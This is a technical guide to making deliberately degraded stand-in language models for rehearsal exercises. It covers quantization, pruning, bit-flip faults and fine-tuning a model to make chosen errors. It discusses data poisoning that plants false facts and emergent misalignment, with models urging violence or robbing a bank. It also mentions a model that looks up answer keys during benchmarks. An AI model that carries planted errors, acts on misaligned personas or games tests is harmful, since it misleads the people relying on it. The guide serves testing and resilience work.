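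An older version of a model is best at imitating outdated knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model's knowledge cutoff as April 2026. If a compensation rule changed in May and the assistant had no document with the new text, GPT-6 Astra would give the old rule in a confident, well-written paragraph. Testers rehearsing this kind of drift don't have to write stale answers themselves, because an older version already produces them and gets follow-up questions wrong in a consistent way. Using an older version also reproduces almost exactly the regression that occurs when a provider restores an old version by mistake.

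Prompts written for the current model make the older version perform even worse. Teams word their prompts to suit the model they have, and for this reason *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a report on a contact-centre product that handles 5.3 million chats a month, describes model and prompt as coupled. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio first took a couple of months to adapt its prompts to a new model, then cut this to a couple of weeks with a structured method. An older model given its successor's prompts may ignore a formatting rule or misread an instruction. Users would have the same trouble if the provider had gone back to the old version, so organisers rehearsing that event should leave the prompts unchanged. In a rehearsal of any other failure, the mismatch adds errors that the failure itself would not cause.

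How often a model refuses can also change sharply between versions. Li found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of moderately obscure questions, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, refused 85%. An office used to the newer model would have noticed a switch to the older one within a day, because the assistant would suddenly have answered nearly everything. Safety scores changed less abruptly in OpenAI's models. In OpenAI's figures for August 2026, Sol and Luna scored 0.959 and 0.957 on difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing, and the older GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.901. This suggests that a sibling is a better choice than an older version for organisers who want refusals to stay the same, although scores on dangerous prompts are only a rough guide to how a model responds to a claims handler.

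An older version is a poor imitation of a sudden serving fault. Organisers can copy the abrupt start by switching the routing at a chosen minute, but the errors will be too regular. Anthropic's 2025 compiler bug could spoil an answer on one try and leave it intact on the next, whereas an older model that doesn't know a rule will usually get it wrong again. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which fifteen small models estimated quantities in 529 questions. Across the questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. Routing by conversation doesn't solve this problem, but routing each message at random partly does, because a repeated question will usually reach the reference model and get a better answer.

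### Whether weaker models make the same mistakes

A weaker model would be a much better stand-in for a faulty strong one if both failed on the same questions. The largest body of evidence on shared errors comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from Hugging Face's public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another leaderboard, Helm. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. The average was 60% on Helm, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, and random choice would give 13%.

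Pairs of models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points for each factor in the Hugging Face data. Pairs of similar size also agreed more often. This favours choosing a stand-in from the same company as the model it replaces. But agreement was also higher between accurate models, and a stand-in is deliberately less accurate than the model it replaces.

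In law the overlap may be larger. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions. In the claims office, a handler who is suspicious of a draft might check it with a different assistant. If the stand-in chose a plausible but wrong clause, the second assistant may well choose the same one and settle her doubts.

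Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate the overlap, because each question has only a few wrong answers. Li found that on open questions about rare facts, models from different companies almost never gave the same wrong answer, and neither did several successive versions from one company. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 never gave the same answer on the 15 questions they both got wrong, but Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did on eight of nine. These counts are tiny, but they suggest that the previous version's wrong answers can be anything from nearly identical to completely different.

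All these figures compare the wrong answers of two models on questions that both failed, not how often the models fail on the same question. In the estimation study, the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59 across questions, and models from one family were no more alike than others. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) compared networks of one design in different sizes. Of the items that either the smallest or the largest network got wrong, 35% were missed by both. The figure would have been 21% if their errors were unrelated, and 42% if the small network had repeated every mistake of the large one and added its own. So the small network made extra errors, as expected, but it also got some items right that the large one missed. These were small convolutional networks, a type used mainly for images, so the result is only a hint about language models.

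None of these studies included a strong model with a serving fault, which is the comparison an exercise needs. The results would probably differ, because a weaker model's mistakes fall mostly on questions that are hard for models in general, while a bug that drops the most probable word can also ruin an easy draft. Handlers probably catch mistakes in routine letters sooner, since they know those answers by heart. An exercise with a weaker model could therefore make staff look slower to notice a problem than they would be in a real fault of that kind.

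### Giveaways and broken workflows

People can detect a substitute model even when it makes the right errors. Speed is the easiest difference to notice. A smaller model from the same family usually answers faster, but the organisers can have the gateway briefly delay its replies. An older version may be slower, which they cannot fix. The Next Web reported that on OSWorld tasks, GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75.

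Length, tone and layout also vary between models. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6, two versions do the same slide-editing job, and the older one leaves out parts of the company template. An office that sends such documents to clients would notice the missing parts before it noticed a wrong number. The number of tool calls can change too. Lovable, a company that builds apps with AI, reported 35–48% fewer tool calls with GPT-5.6 than with its previous model, so a swap back would show up on any dashboard that counts them.

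The previous release may be the least noticeable substitute when its style is close to the reference model's. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for catching providers that secretly substitute cheaper models, detected the previous release of a Qwen model less easily than smaller models from the same family, and detected a model from another company most easily.

Old versions do not stay available for long. The contact-centre team had to change models about every 12 months because the provider withdrew the old one. An office that runs an exercise every year may find that last year's stand-in is no longer available, which makes the two results hard to compare. The office can avoid this by keeping a copy of a model with downloadable weights, but this helps only if that model belongs to the same family as the shared model or closely resembles it.

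A swap can also break the software around the model. *LLM failover is not cloud failover*, an essay by ryanmcdonaldus about switching providers in an emergency, lists what a workflow depends on: the exact output format, calls to the right tool with valid arguments, sensible behaviour when a tool fails, and refusals in the expected places. If the claims system expects a clause number in a particular field and the stand-in puts it in a sentence, the handler gets an error message instead of a bad draft. She reports it and the IT desk finds the cause in an hour, so the organisers have rehearsed an outage rather than a silent loss of quality.

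To prevent this, organisers can run a few hundred saved requests through the stand-in beforehand and reject any model whose output the software cannot read. They should also check the gateway's fallback rules. Databricks' gateway, for example, sends a request to a backup model when the first attempt fails with a server error or a rate limit. If the backup is the reference model, a stand-in that often hits its rate limit will answer fewer requests than planned, and quality will fall by less than the organisers calculated. A reply in the wrong format doesn't trigger the fallback, because the gateway treats the request as successful.

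## Running the same model at lower precision or with worse settings

People can recognise a smaller or older model by its tone, its layout or the questions it declines. Organisers can avoid many of these giveaways by keeping the shared model and making it perform worse. If the model's weights can be downloaded, organisers can store them less precisely, change some at random or remove parts of the model. They can't do this with a closed model such as Claude or GPT, but they can still change its settings and the text it receives.

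### How rounding changes an answer

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest value on a coarse scale. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest method. The software calculates a step size by dividing the largest weight in a group, ignoring its sign, by 2^(N−1) − 1, where N is the number of bits. It then divides every weight in the group by the step size, rounds to the nearest whole number and stores that number. When the model runs, the software multiplies each stored number by the step size.

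With 4 bits the divisor is 7, so a group whose largest weight is 0.70 has a step of 0.10. A weight of −0.33 is stored as −3 and used as −0.30. The table shows how four weights change at three levels of precision.

| Original weight | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| −0.33 | −0.331 | −0.30 | −0.23 |
| 0.12 | 0.121 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 0.04 | 0.039 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
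| Sum: 0.53 | 0.529 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The last row shows the sum this part of the model would compute if every input were 1. At 4 bits the errors partly cancel and the sum is off by 0.03, while at 3 bits it is off by 0.17. A single very large weight can do more harm. If the group also contained a weight of 7.0, the 4-bit step would be 1.0, and −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04 would all become zero. For this reason, quantization software often gives each group of 128 weights its own step.

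Each layer of the model computes thousands of such sums and passes the results to the next layer, which also has rounded weights. Many of the rounding errors cancel and some add up, so the model ends with slightly different probabilities for the next token. The most likely token is usually still the same, but when two candidates have close probabilities, rounding can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different text.

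How much a changed token matters depends on the token. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) reports an experiment that replaced single tokens with plausible alternatives. Replacing a digit changed the judged outcome 23.3% of the time, and replacing a punctuation mark changed it 3.3% of the time, although the model had been almost equally confident about both. A quantized claims assistant could therefore write a normal-looking paragraph that contains the wrong sum.

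Labels such as w4a16 give the number of bits used for the weights (w) and the activations (a), which are the intermediate results each layer passes to the next. A w4a16 model has 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, and a w8a8 model uses 8 bits for both. FP8 is an 8-bit format whose values are closer together near zero than far from it. An 8-bit cache compresses the KV cache and leaves the weights unchanged. The KV cache stores intermediate results for earlier text so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

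### What ordinary quantization costs

The most careful public measurements come from *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon, 2026), which tested ready-made quantized models on up to 25,282 benchmark questions. The results include the flip rate, the share of questions that either the original or the quantized model gets right, but not both.

| Version | Accuracy lost (points) | Flip rate |
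|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged and run again | −0.02 | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, w8a8 | 0.02 | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FP8 | −0.04 | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit cache | 0.79 | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, w4a16 | 1.73 | 12.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1, w4a16 | 0.87 | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, w8a8 | 0.61 | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, w4a16 | 39.46 | 53.1% |

The 4-bit version of the small Llama model got 1,816 questions wrong that the original had got right, but it also got 1,378 right that the original had got wrong, so most of the changes cancelled out in the average. A handler would notice these changes only if she knew what the original had answered.

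A loss of 1.73 points would give the claims office about 21 more bad drafts a day among its 1,200, or one more for each handler every three days. Even if organisers sent every request to this version, they couldn't raise the rate from 2 bad drafts in 100 to 8, and sending only some requests would make the loss smaller. Ordinary quantization is often too mild for an exercise, and 8-bit versions almost always are.

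Losses on some tests were larger than the average. The same 4-bit model fell from 45.2% to 41.2% on difficult mathematics and from 74.9% to 71.0% on a test of following exact formatting instructions, but it lost less than half a point on a set of mixed reasoning tasks.

The 4-bit version of the 70B model has the opposite problem. Its accuracy fell from 57% to 18%, which Kübler and colleagues attribute to an apparent bug in vLLM, the program that served it, because a spot check with other software showed a much smaller drop. An organisation that hosts its own model could well install a broken build like this by accident, but its staff would notice within minutes. Organisers could send it only 15% of requests, which would reduce the average loss to about 6 points, but the errors would still be too easy to notice. The model's score for following instructions fell from 89% to 13%, so many of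 its drafts would probably be unreadable to the claims software or absurd to a handler.

### Where quantization hurts most

Organisers can get a larger loss from a 4-bit version by giving it tasks it does badly, most clearly those with long inputs. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with five quantization methods, mostly on inputs of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. The two 8-bit methods reduced performance by less than 1% on average, and the worst 4-bit method, NF4, reduced it by 6.9%. Losses grew with input length. In a search for facts hidden in long texts in 26 languages, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59% under NF4, while the similarly large Qwen2.5 72B gained 0.6%.

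Kaplan tested the same NF4 format on two smaller models and found no measurable loss. Kaplan's 220 prompts were short questions and small tasks, so the two results don't contradict each other. But if organisers check a quantized stand-in on short questions and then use it on claim files of several hundred pages, the exercise may be far harsher than they planned.

Lower precision also damages difficult reasoning more than easy reasoning. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found up to four times as much damage on competition mathematics as on primary-school problems. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) reports the same pattern, with the largest losses in small models.

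The evidence on languages is more disputed. Marchisio and colleagues quantized a 103-billion-parameter model to 4 bits and evaluated it with automatic tests and human raters. The automatic scores fell by 0.3% in French and 1.7% in Japanese, but the raters reported drops of 16.6% and 16.0%. The raters saw the original and quantized answers side by side and were encouraged to avoid ties, which brings out small differences. A handler sees only one answer, so these figures probably overstate what she would notice. Even so, the gap between the automatic and human results is a reason not to rely on automatic scores to decide that a stand-in is harmless.

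On long texts, Mekala and colleagues found that losses in other languages were up to five times as large as in English. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no such gap for Llama 3.3 70B, but it used only automatic tests, and it acknowledges that native speakers might have judged differently. An insurer with a Japanese branch should at least test the stand-in in Japanese. Otherwise the first complaints may all come from that branch, and the investigators will look for a local cause.

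*Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) calls it exceptionally difficult to tell from a single response that a model is quantized. A technical team can do better with many responses. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) identifies a 4-bit version by comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy. Some quantized models also become noticeably more evasive. When Mekala and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B for short biographies, 29% of its answers contained no checkable facts, and the share rose to 52% under NF4 quantization. Handlers would complain about such evasive answers long before they found a wrong clause.

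### Fewer bits, missing layers and damaged weights

If 4-bit quantization degrades a model too little, organisers can try 3-bit. The smallest model that Liu and colleagues tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, lost 1.4 points at 4 bits and at least 10.7 at 3 bits. Kaplan had a second AI model rate answers from 1 to 7 and found that the same 3-bit method lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rating by 0.7 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 1.8. About 23% of the Llama model's answers also fell into repetition, compared with 7% before quantization, while only 1% of Qwen's did. With so little repetition, the 3-bit Qwen model might pass for a normal model that makes more mistakes, which the 3-bit Llama model would not.

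Organisers can also set some of the weights to zero. Kübler and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B with half its weights zeroed and some retraining afterwards. It scored only 2.6 points lower overall, though 21% of the answers flipped, and it beat the original on three of the six benchmarks.

Removing whole layers does more selective damage. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Removing some layers made almost no difference. Removing others sharply reduced scores in school mathematics and programming but barely affected summaries of news articles. The mathematics collapsed because the models had become bad at basic arithmetic such as (7 + 5) − 6, though their text often stayed fluent. The Qwen model also made many more mistakes in closing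 brackets without its 23rd layer.

An assistant damaged like this might summarise a claimant's letter well but get the compensation wrong. That could make a good rehearsal, since a handler who finds the summary accurate may not redo the calculation. Organisers can't predict which layer will have this effect, but they can try them all and pick the stand-in whose mistakes best fit the failure profile. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so it offers 28 candidates.

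It's easy to remove too many layers. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, found that removing two or three layers from Qwen3-8B made its long reasoning collapse, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only gradually. With one layer removed, the model kept reconsidering a correct answer, or repeated the same line of arithmetic until it ran out of space. Many products hide the reasoning, so users would wait a long time and then get a poor answer. Retraining on 10,000 examples did not restore the lost ability. Kaplan went further and ran only the first 15 of Qwen's 28 layers, which cut the number of correct mathematics problems from 19 of 27 to 6 and caused about a tenth of all answers to go off topic.

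Randomly damaging a model's weights imitates a real hardware fault. Server memory can usually correct one wrong bit but not two at once. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) therefore flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight for each faulty run. They compared more than 4,300 faulty runs with more than 2,400 clean ones across 218 tasks.

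A random fault that flips one bit in one of the model's 27 billion weights can have no visible effect or ruin the model, depending on the bit. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, flipping the last bit of a weight changes it by less than 1%, whereas flipping the highest bit of its exponent can multiply it by about 10^38.

In a benchmark of smart-home commands, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, but the average output grew by 51.3%. Across all three benchmarks, output grew by 38.0%, nearly all of it from what Rubey and colleagues call token storms, in which the model repeats one token until it reaches its limit. Depending on the model, 1.3% to 11.3% of the faulty runs in a second benchmark had a token storm, and no agent recovered from one. Agents did better with malformed tool calls, still completing the task in 3.3% to 25.9% of cases, for example by noticing that nothing had changed and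 trying again.

A few faults left the agent writing fluently and taking correctly formatted actions that were nonetheless wrong: a misread number, an unjustified change to a payment, a report sent to the wrong person. An exercise needs errors like these, but the study does not report how common they are. Organisers would have to generate many random faults, test each one and save the damaged copies whose errors are hard to notice. A fresh random fault introduced on the day would most likely have no effect or make the model repeat one word for pages.

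They would also have to test the chosen copy for security. On average, the faults hardly changed how often agents obeyed malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. But when Rubey and colleagues took one fault that had caused such a failure and reran it on every task in that benchmark, the attacks succeeded 43% of the time instead of 31%, while the agent did its ordinary work as well as before. That fault was a hand-picked bad case, but a claims assistant reads letters from strangers, and a copy with such a weakness could do harm while appearing to work normally.

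### Lowering the reasoning effort

With a closed model, the simplest way to reduce quality is to lower the reasoning effort, which providers usually let customers set for each request. The gateway can change this setting as it forwards the request. How much this worsens the answers, if at all, depends on the model.

*CaveBench* (2026) tested two models on the same 200 six-step physics questions at low and high effort. OpenAI's Sol got 59.5% right at low effort and 74.0% at high effort, but Google's Gemini fell from 15.5% at low effort to 8.0% at high effort. Organisers who lowered that Gemini model's effort to rehearse a loss of quality would have improved its results on these questions. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on company data, raising effort from high to extra-high added 1.9 to 11.5 points to the scores of the GPT-6 and Claude models, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored about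 the same at medium and high effort.

The drop in quality depends as much on the task as on the model. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 logic problems of increasing length. On the shorter problems, the model got 97.7% right at low effort and 99.9% at high effort. On the longest, it got 64.5% and 94.0%, although the gap shrank to 12 points when the same problems were put in an equivalent form. Lower effort could therefore have little effect on routine letters but cause errors in complicated claims. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) found that more reasoning made the Claude 5.5 models much better at tasks that gave them incorrect physics. A low-effort assistant may likewise be more likely to accept a handler's false premise.

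Changing the reasoning effort barely affects some abilities. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), raising GPT-5.5's effort from none to the highest level improved its score on a set of visual tasks only from 2.4% to 10.6%. If the office uses its assistant mainly to inspect photographs of damaged cars, lowering the effort may not degrade the assistant enough for the rehearsal.

Published benchmark scores can exaggerate how much quality will drop when organisers lower a model's effort setting. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, found that GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the official solution to programming tasks in the project's history 15.9% of the time at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Part of the apparent benefit of higher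 effort therefore came from looking up answers, which a claims handler's letters don't contain.

The effort setting also changes how an agent works. In one benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 checked its own work an average of 12.3 times at the highest setting tested and 6.6 times at the lowest, counting only tasks that it passed at both. On programming tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the cost fell from $1.24 at extra-high effort to $0.27 at low. Someone who watches the bill could notice the change before anyone who reads the drafts. That clue would be realistic in an imitation of the Claude Code regression, because lower effort reduced thinking time and usage in the real case too.

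Switching reasoning off altogether is riskier because it can make an assistant slow and expensive without making its finished work worse. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it made 21.5 calls without reasoning, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much. Sun and colleagues explain that agents can make up for missing reasoning by taking more steps.

### Deleted history, harmful instructions and shortened context

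Anthropic published enough detail about the Claude Code faults of spring 2026 for other organisations to recreate them. Organisers can lower the effort by changing one parameter. To recreate the deleted reasoning, they can use the API option Anthropic named for clearing old reasoning, with the value that keeps only the latest block. Once a session has been idle for an hour, a gateway can send that option with every subsequent request, as the faulty software did. The exact wording of the brevity instruction is public, so organisers can paste it into the system prompt.

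Applying the original bug to the same kind of model can reproduce the loss of quality almost exactly. A quantized or smaller stand-in matches only the features that organisers thought to measure. If organisers delete the model's reasoning in the same way the bug did, the copy should also have the features that nobody recorded, such as what the model says when a user asks why it made an edit, or whether a second attempt helps.

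The effect can differ with another model or another kind of work. Anthropic says the brevity instruction hurt coding in combination with other prompt changes. A newer model that drafts letters might lose nothing. An assistant that handles each letter in a new conversation has no earlier reasoning to delete. Organisers who copy the setting therefore need to measure the loss again. An added instruction can also reveal the exercise, because the assistant may quote it to a handler who asks why its replies have become so short.

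Shortening the context means leaving out part of the model's usual input, such as the start of a long conversation or the oldest documents in a file. This can also happen in a real system when somebody sets a length limit too low. Suppose the gateway removes the ten oldest documents from every claim file. If 12% of the handlers' questions depend on those documents, and the model guesses wrongly in half of these cases, the office gets about 6 more bad drafts per 100, the increase that ordinary quantization could not produce. The gateway also logs which documents it removed from each request, so the people scoring the exercise know where to look for errors first.

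In the other half of those cases, the model might respond that it can't find the document. The handler can see the document on her own screen, so she reports a technical fault, and the IT desk soon finds the limit. Organisers can check beforehand how often this happens by running saved requests with the same documents removed. If it happens often, they can shorten the documents instead of removing them, though the model may flag a text that stops mid-sentence.

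Changing a model's settings cannot reproduce faults that arise inside the provider's servers or in training. A customer of a closed model cannot recreate Anthropic's 2025 compiler error, a damaged weight in a server's memory or a provider's unannounced switch to a quantized version. Telling a model to flatter the user can imitate some of GPT-4o's sycophancy, but not the training changes that caused it.

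Organisations that run a model on their own servers can imitate the compiler error much more closely. They can add a few lines of code that occasionally remove the most probable token before the model picks its next one. The same question would then fail once and succeed the next time, as it did in the original, and organisers could set how often this happens. But an organisation that normally uses a closed model would have to switch to an open one, which would have the same giveaways as any other substitute.

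## Fine-tuning a model to make chosen mistakes

Some exercises depend on one particular mistake, but organisers can't choose which mistakes a smaller, quantized or badly configured model makes. A hospital may want to know whether its pharmacists would catch an assistant that applies the adult dosage limit to children, or a bank whether anyone would notice advice based on last year's regulations. Fine-tuning can teach a model an error like this while most of its other work stays normal. The model learns a wrong rule that it can apply to new cases and defend when somebody objects, so the error can survive follow-up questions that would often expose a planted answer.

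If the failure profile only requires more errors in general, using a weaker model takes far less work than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is most realistic for organisations that already fine-tune their own assistant, because a batch of outdated case files could accidentally get into their training data and cause a real regression by the same mechanism.

### Writing the examples

Suppose the insurer doesn't cover water damage from a leak that went on for more than 14 days before the customer found it. The organisers want the assistant to misread this exclusion and count the days until the customer filed the claim. If a pipe began to leak on 3 March, and the customer found the leak on 8 March and claimed on 25 March, the insurer should pay, because the customer found the leak after 5 days. The assistant instead counts 22 days and drafts a rejection. If the two readings lead to different decisions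 in 240 of the office's 1,200 daily drafts, and the assistant gets 30% of those wrong, it adds 72 bad drafts a day, which raises the office's share of bad drafts from 2% to 8%.

Each training example is a letter and a draft reply. In the corrupted examples, the draft has to show how the assistant reached the wrong decision. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to make a chosen algebra error, such as turning a(bx + c) into abx + c. The models could learn to make the error at least 90% of the time when the examples showed every step, but made it less than 30% of the time when the examples contained only the final answer, even after 1,600 examples. A corrupted draft should therefore give the 22 days as its reason for rejecting the claim.

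Organisers can have another model write these drafts, but they need to check that every draft contains the intended mistake and not a different one. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, built such a check into their method for simulating students' errors. The method generates wrong answers from a misconception, infers misconceptions from wrong answers, and uses the agreement between the two to select good examples.

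If the assistant answers from memory, organisers can teach it an outdated regulation by training it on invented circulars, handbooks and news items that all state the old rule. According to *Believe It or Not* (2025), such documents work better when they agree with one another and state the false fact directly, while realism matters much less. An office that wants a different error every year could try the method in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), which trains a model once to accept false facts placed in its prompt. This worked nearly as well as training the model separately on each fact in some tests, but fell short in others.

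### Confining the error

A model trained only on corrupted examples will probably make the error where it doesn't belong. When Liu and colleagues trained models on a single algebra error, the models also got worse at equations to which the error didn't apply. Adding correct examples mostly solved this, sometimes with only one correct example for every four corrupted ones, and the models still made the error 90–95% of the time on problems where it did apply. Training on ten errors at once didn't cause this problem, but the requests told those models whether to solve a problem correctly or make a particular error, whereas a stand-in has to make its error without being asked.

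A first attempt for the claims office might use 800 corrupted leak letters and 800 correct drafts. Some of the correct drafts should concern leaks that did last more than 14 days, or claims that arrived promptly, so that the model doesn't just learn to reject every leak. Others should cover theft and storm damage, which have their own time limits and are where the error is most likely to spread. Adding a few thousand ordinary office requests would help keep the rest of the model's behavior normal.

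Some evidence suggests that a model can be trained to make a chosen error with little effect on its general test scores. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* describes models fine-tuned to recommend harmful drug combinations or suggest particular scans. The models made the chosen recommendation more often as the corrupted share of the training data increased, yet the GPT-4 versions scored about as well as the original on three public medical benchmarks. This is encouraging for organisers, but it also means they can't use a benchmark score to check whether a model has learned the error.

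### The add-on to the weights

Organisers don't have to retrain the whole model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, a grid of numbers with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses this matrix instead:

W′ = W + s × (α / r) × B × A

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. A small rank r keeps the add-on small. The constant α sets the strength of the add-on, and s is an adjustable setting that stays at 1 during training. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from the unchanged model. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together have 262,144 at rank 32, or 1.6% as many.

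*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) used rank 32 and α = 64 for models of up to 671 billion parameters. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) used the same values in a variant that divides α by the square root of the rank. Training the add-on for a 32-billion-parameter model took one GPU, while retraining all the weights took eight larger ones.

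After training, organisers can lower s to weaken the error, and setting it to zero restores the original model. Halving s doesn't necessarily halve the number of errors, so organisers need to try several settings and count the mistakes at each.

### Getting the error rate to 30%

Corrupting 30% of the leak examples to make the assistant misread 30% of the letters could easily produce no misreadings at all. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of wrong answers. The table shows the percentage of test answers that an AI judge then rated poor or dangerous.

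| Wrong answers in training | Code, obvious errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| 25% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| 75% | 29% | 41% | 10% |
| 90% | 49% | 90% | 85% |

According to the paper's abstract, performance degrades dramatically when 10–25% of the data is incorrect, but these figures show almost no harm at that level. The unmodified GPT-4o gave poor or dangerous answers 4% of the time on code and none of the time on law.

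Part of the explanation is that Ouyang and colleagues tested the models at temperature 0. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0 the model always takes the most probable one. If the choice between the right and wrong readings comes down to one token, and a model has learned to give the wrong one a probability of 30%, it makes the mistake 30% of the time at temperature 1, about 16% at 0.5 and never at 0. GPT-4o's earlier training must also have had a large effect, since the legal model still gave acceptable answers to 90% of questions after training on data in which 75% of the answers were subtly wrong.

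*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports a related effect in small models trained on mathematics problems with consistent errors. The models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training examples followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

It seems easier to train the model to misread the clause nearly every time and use the gateway to set the error rate. If the stand-in misreads 90% of the relevant letters it receives, and the gateway sends it a third of them and the rest to the reference model, the stand-in will misread about 30% of all relevant letters. The organisers can then change the severity during the exercise by adjusting the share sent to the stand-in, without any more training.

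If the profile includes an error that persists when a handler resubmits a letter, the gateway should choose by claim number rather than at random, so that the same third of the claims always goes to the stand-in. Either way, organisers should measure the final rate on letters the model has not seen. If they measure 30% on 200 letters, the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 36%. With 1,000 letters, the range narrows to about 27% to 33%.

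### Bad behaviour outside the chosen task

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of mistake can also change its behavior in unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. When they then asked it questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick money or called for the eradication of humanity. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the often-quoted 20% rate of such answers comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

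Claims letters are more like advice than code, and advice appears to be riskier. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in fields including health, law and personal finance. Every set of wrong answers caused more misalignment than insecure code did, although the researchers suspect this was because of how they generated the data. When a user asked a model trained on bad car maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, which is a drawback because an exercise needs subtle errors.

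Wang and colleagues explain why bad behavior spreads beyond the training examples by pointing to characters that a model learns from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious or sarcastic character because that character is more likely to give such advice, but it also behaves badly elsewhere. If this explanation is right, one misread clause among thousands of good drafts should do less damage than a whole set of reckless advice. That is plausible, but none of these studies tested such a narrow error.

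The size of the effect varies widely between models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open models they trained on insecure code showed it in both runs. Those two had more than 200 billion parameters. Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 behave worse. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared eight open models across 13 training sets and found no clear link between a model's size and the effect. On their scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible behaviour), Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.001, perhaps because the add-on reached less of Qwen's unusual architecture. Versions trained on good answers to the same prompts barely changed, so the bad content caused the effect rather than fine-tuning itself.

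A loss of coherence may be as much of a problem for an exercise as malice, because it would reveal the stand-in. In Domingues and colleagues' tests, the share of coherent answers from Qwen3-8B fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points.

### Limiting the spread

Keeping the corrupted examples in the minority helps. Ouyang and colleagues found that 39% of answers to unrelated questions were malicious when 90% of the financial training data was subtly wrong, 5% when 75% was wrong, and none at 50% or below. But Wang and colleagues saw misalignment once 25% of the health advice was incorrect, so no single share is safe for every kind of data.

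More worryingly, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that mixing in good data can stop the bad behaviour from appearing in standard tests but leave it in place for prompts that resemble the bad examples. A claims assistant would handle such prompts all day. Organisers should therefore test it on leak letters and similar kinds of claim, including letters from distressed customers, rather than rely on a general questionnaire. The eight standard questions are a poor guide anyway. Domingues and colleagues found two training sets whose models scored zero on them, although one set had made the models more discriminatory and the other had made them more deceptive.

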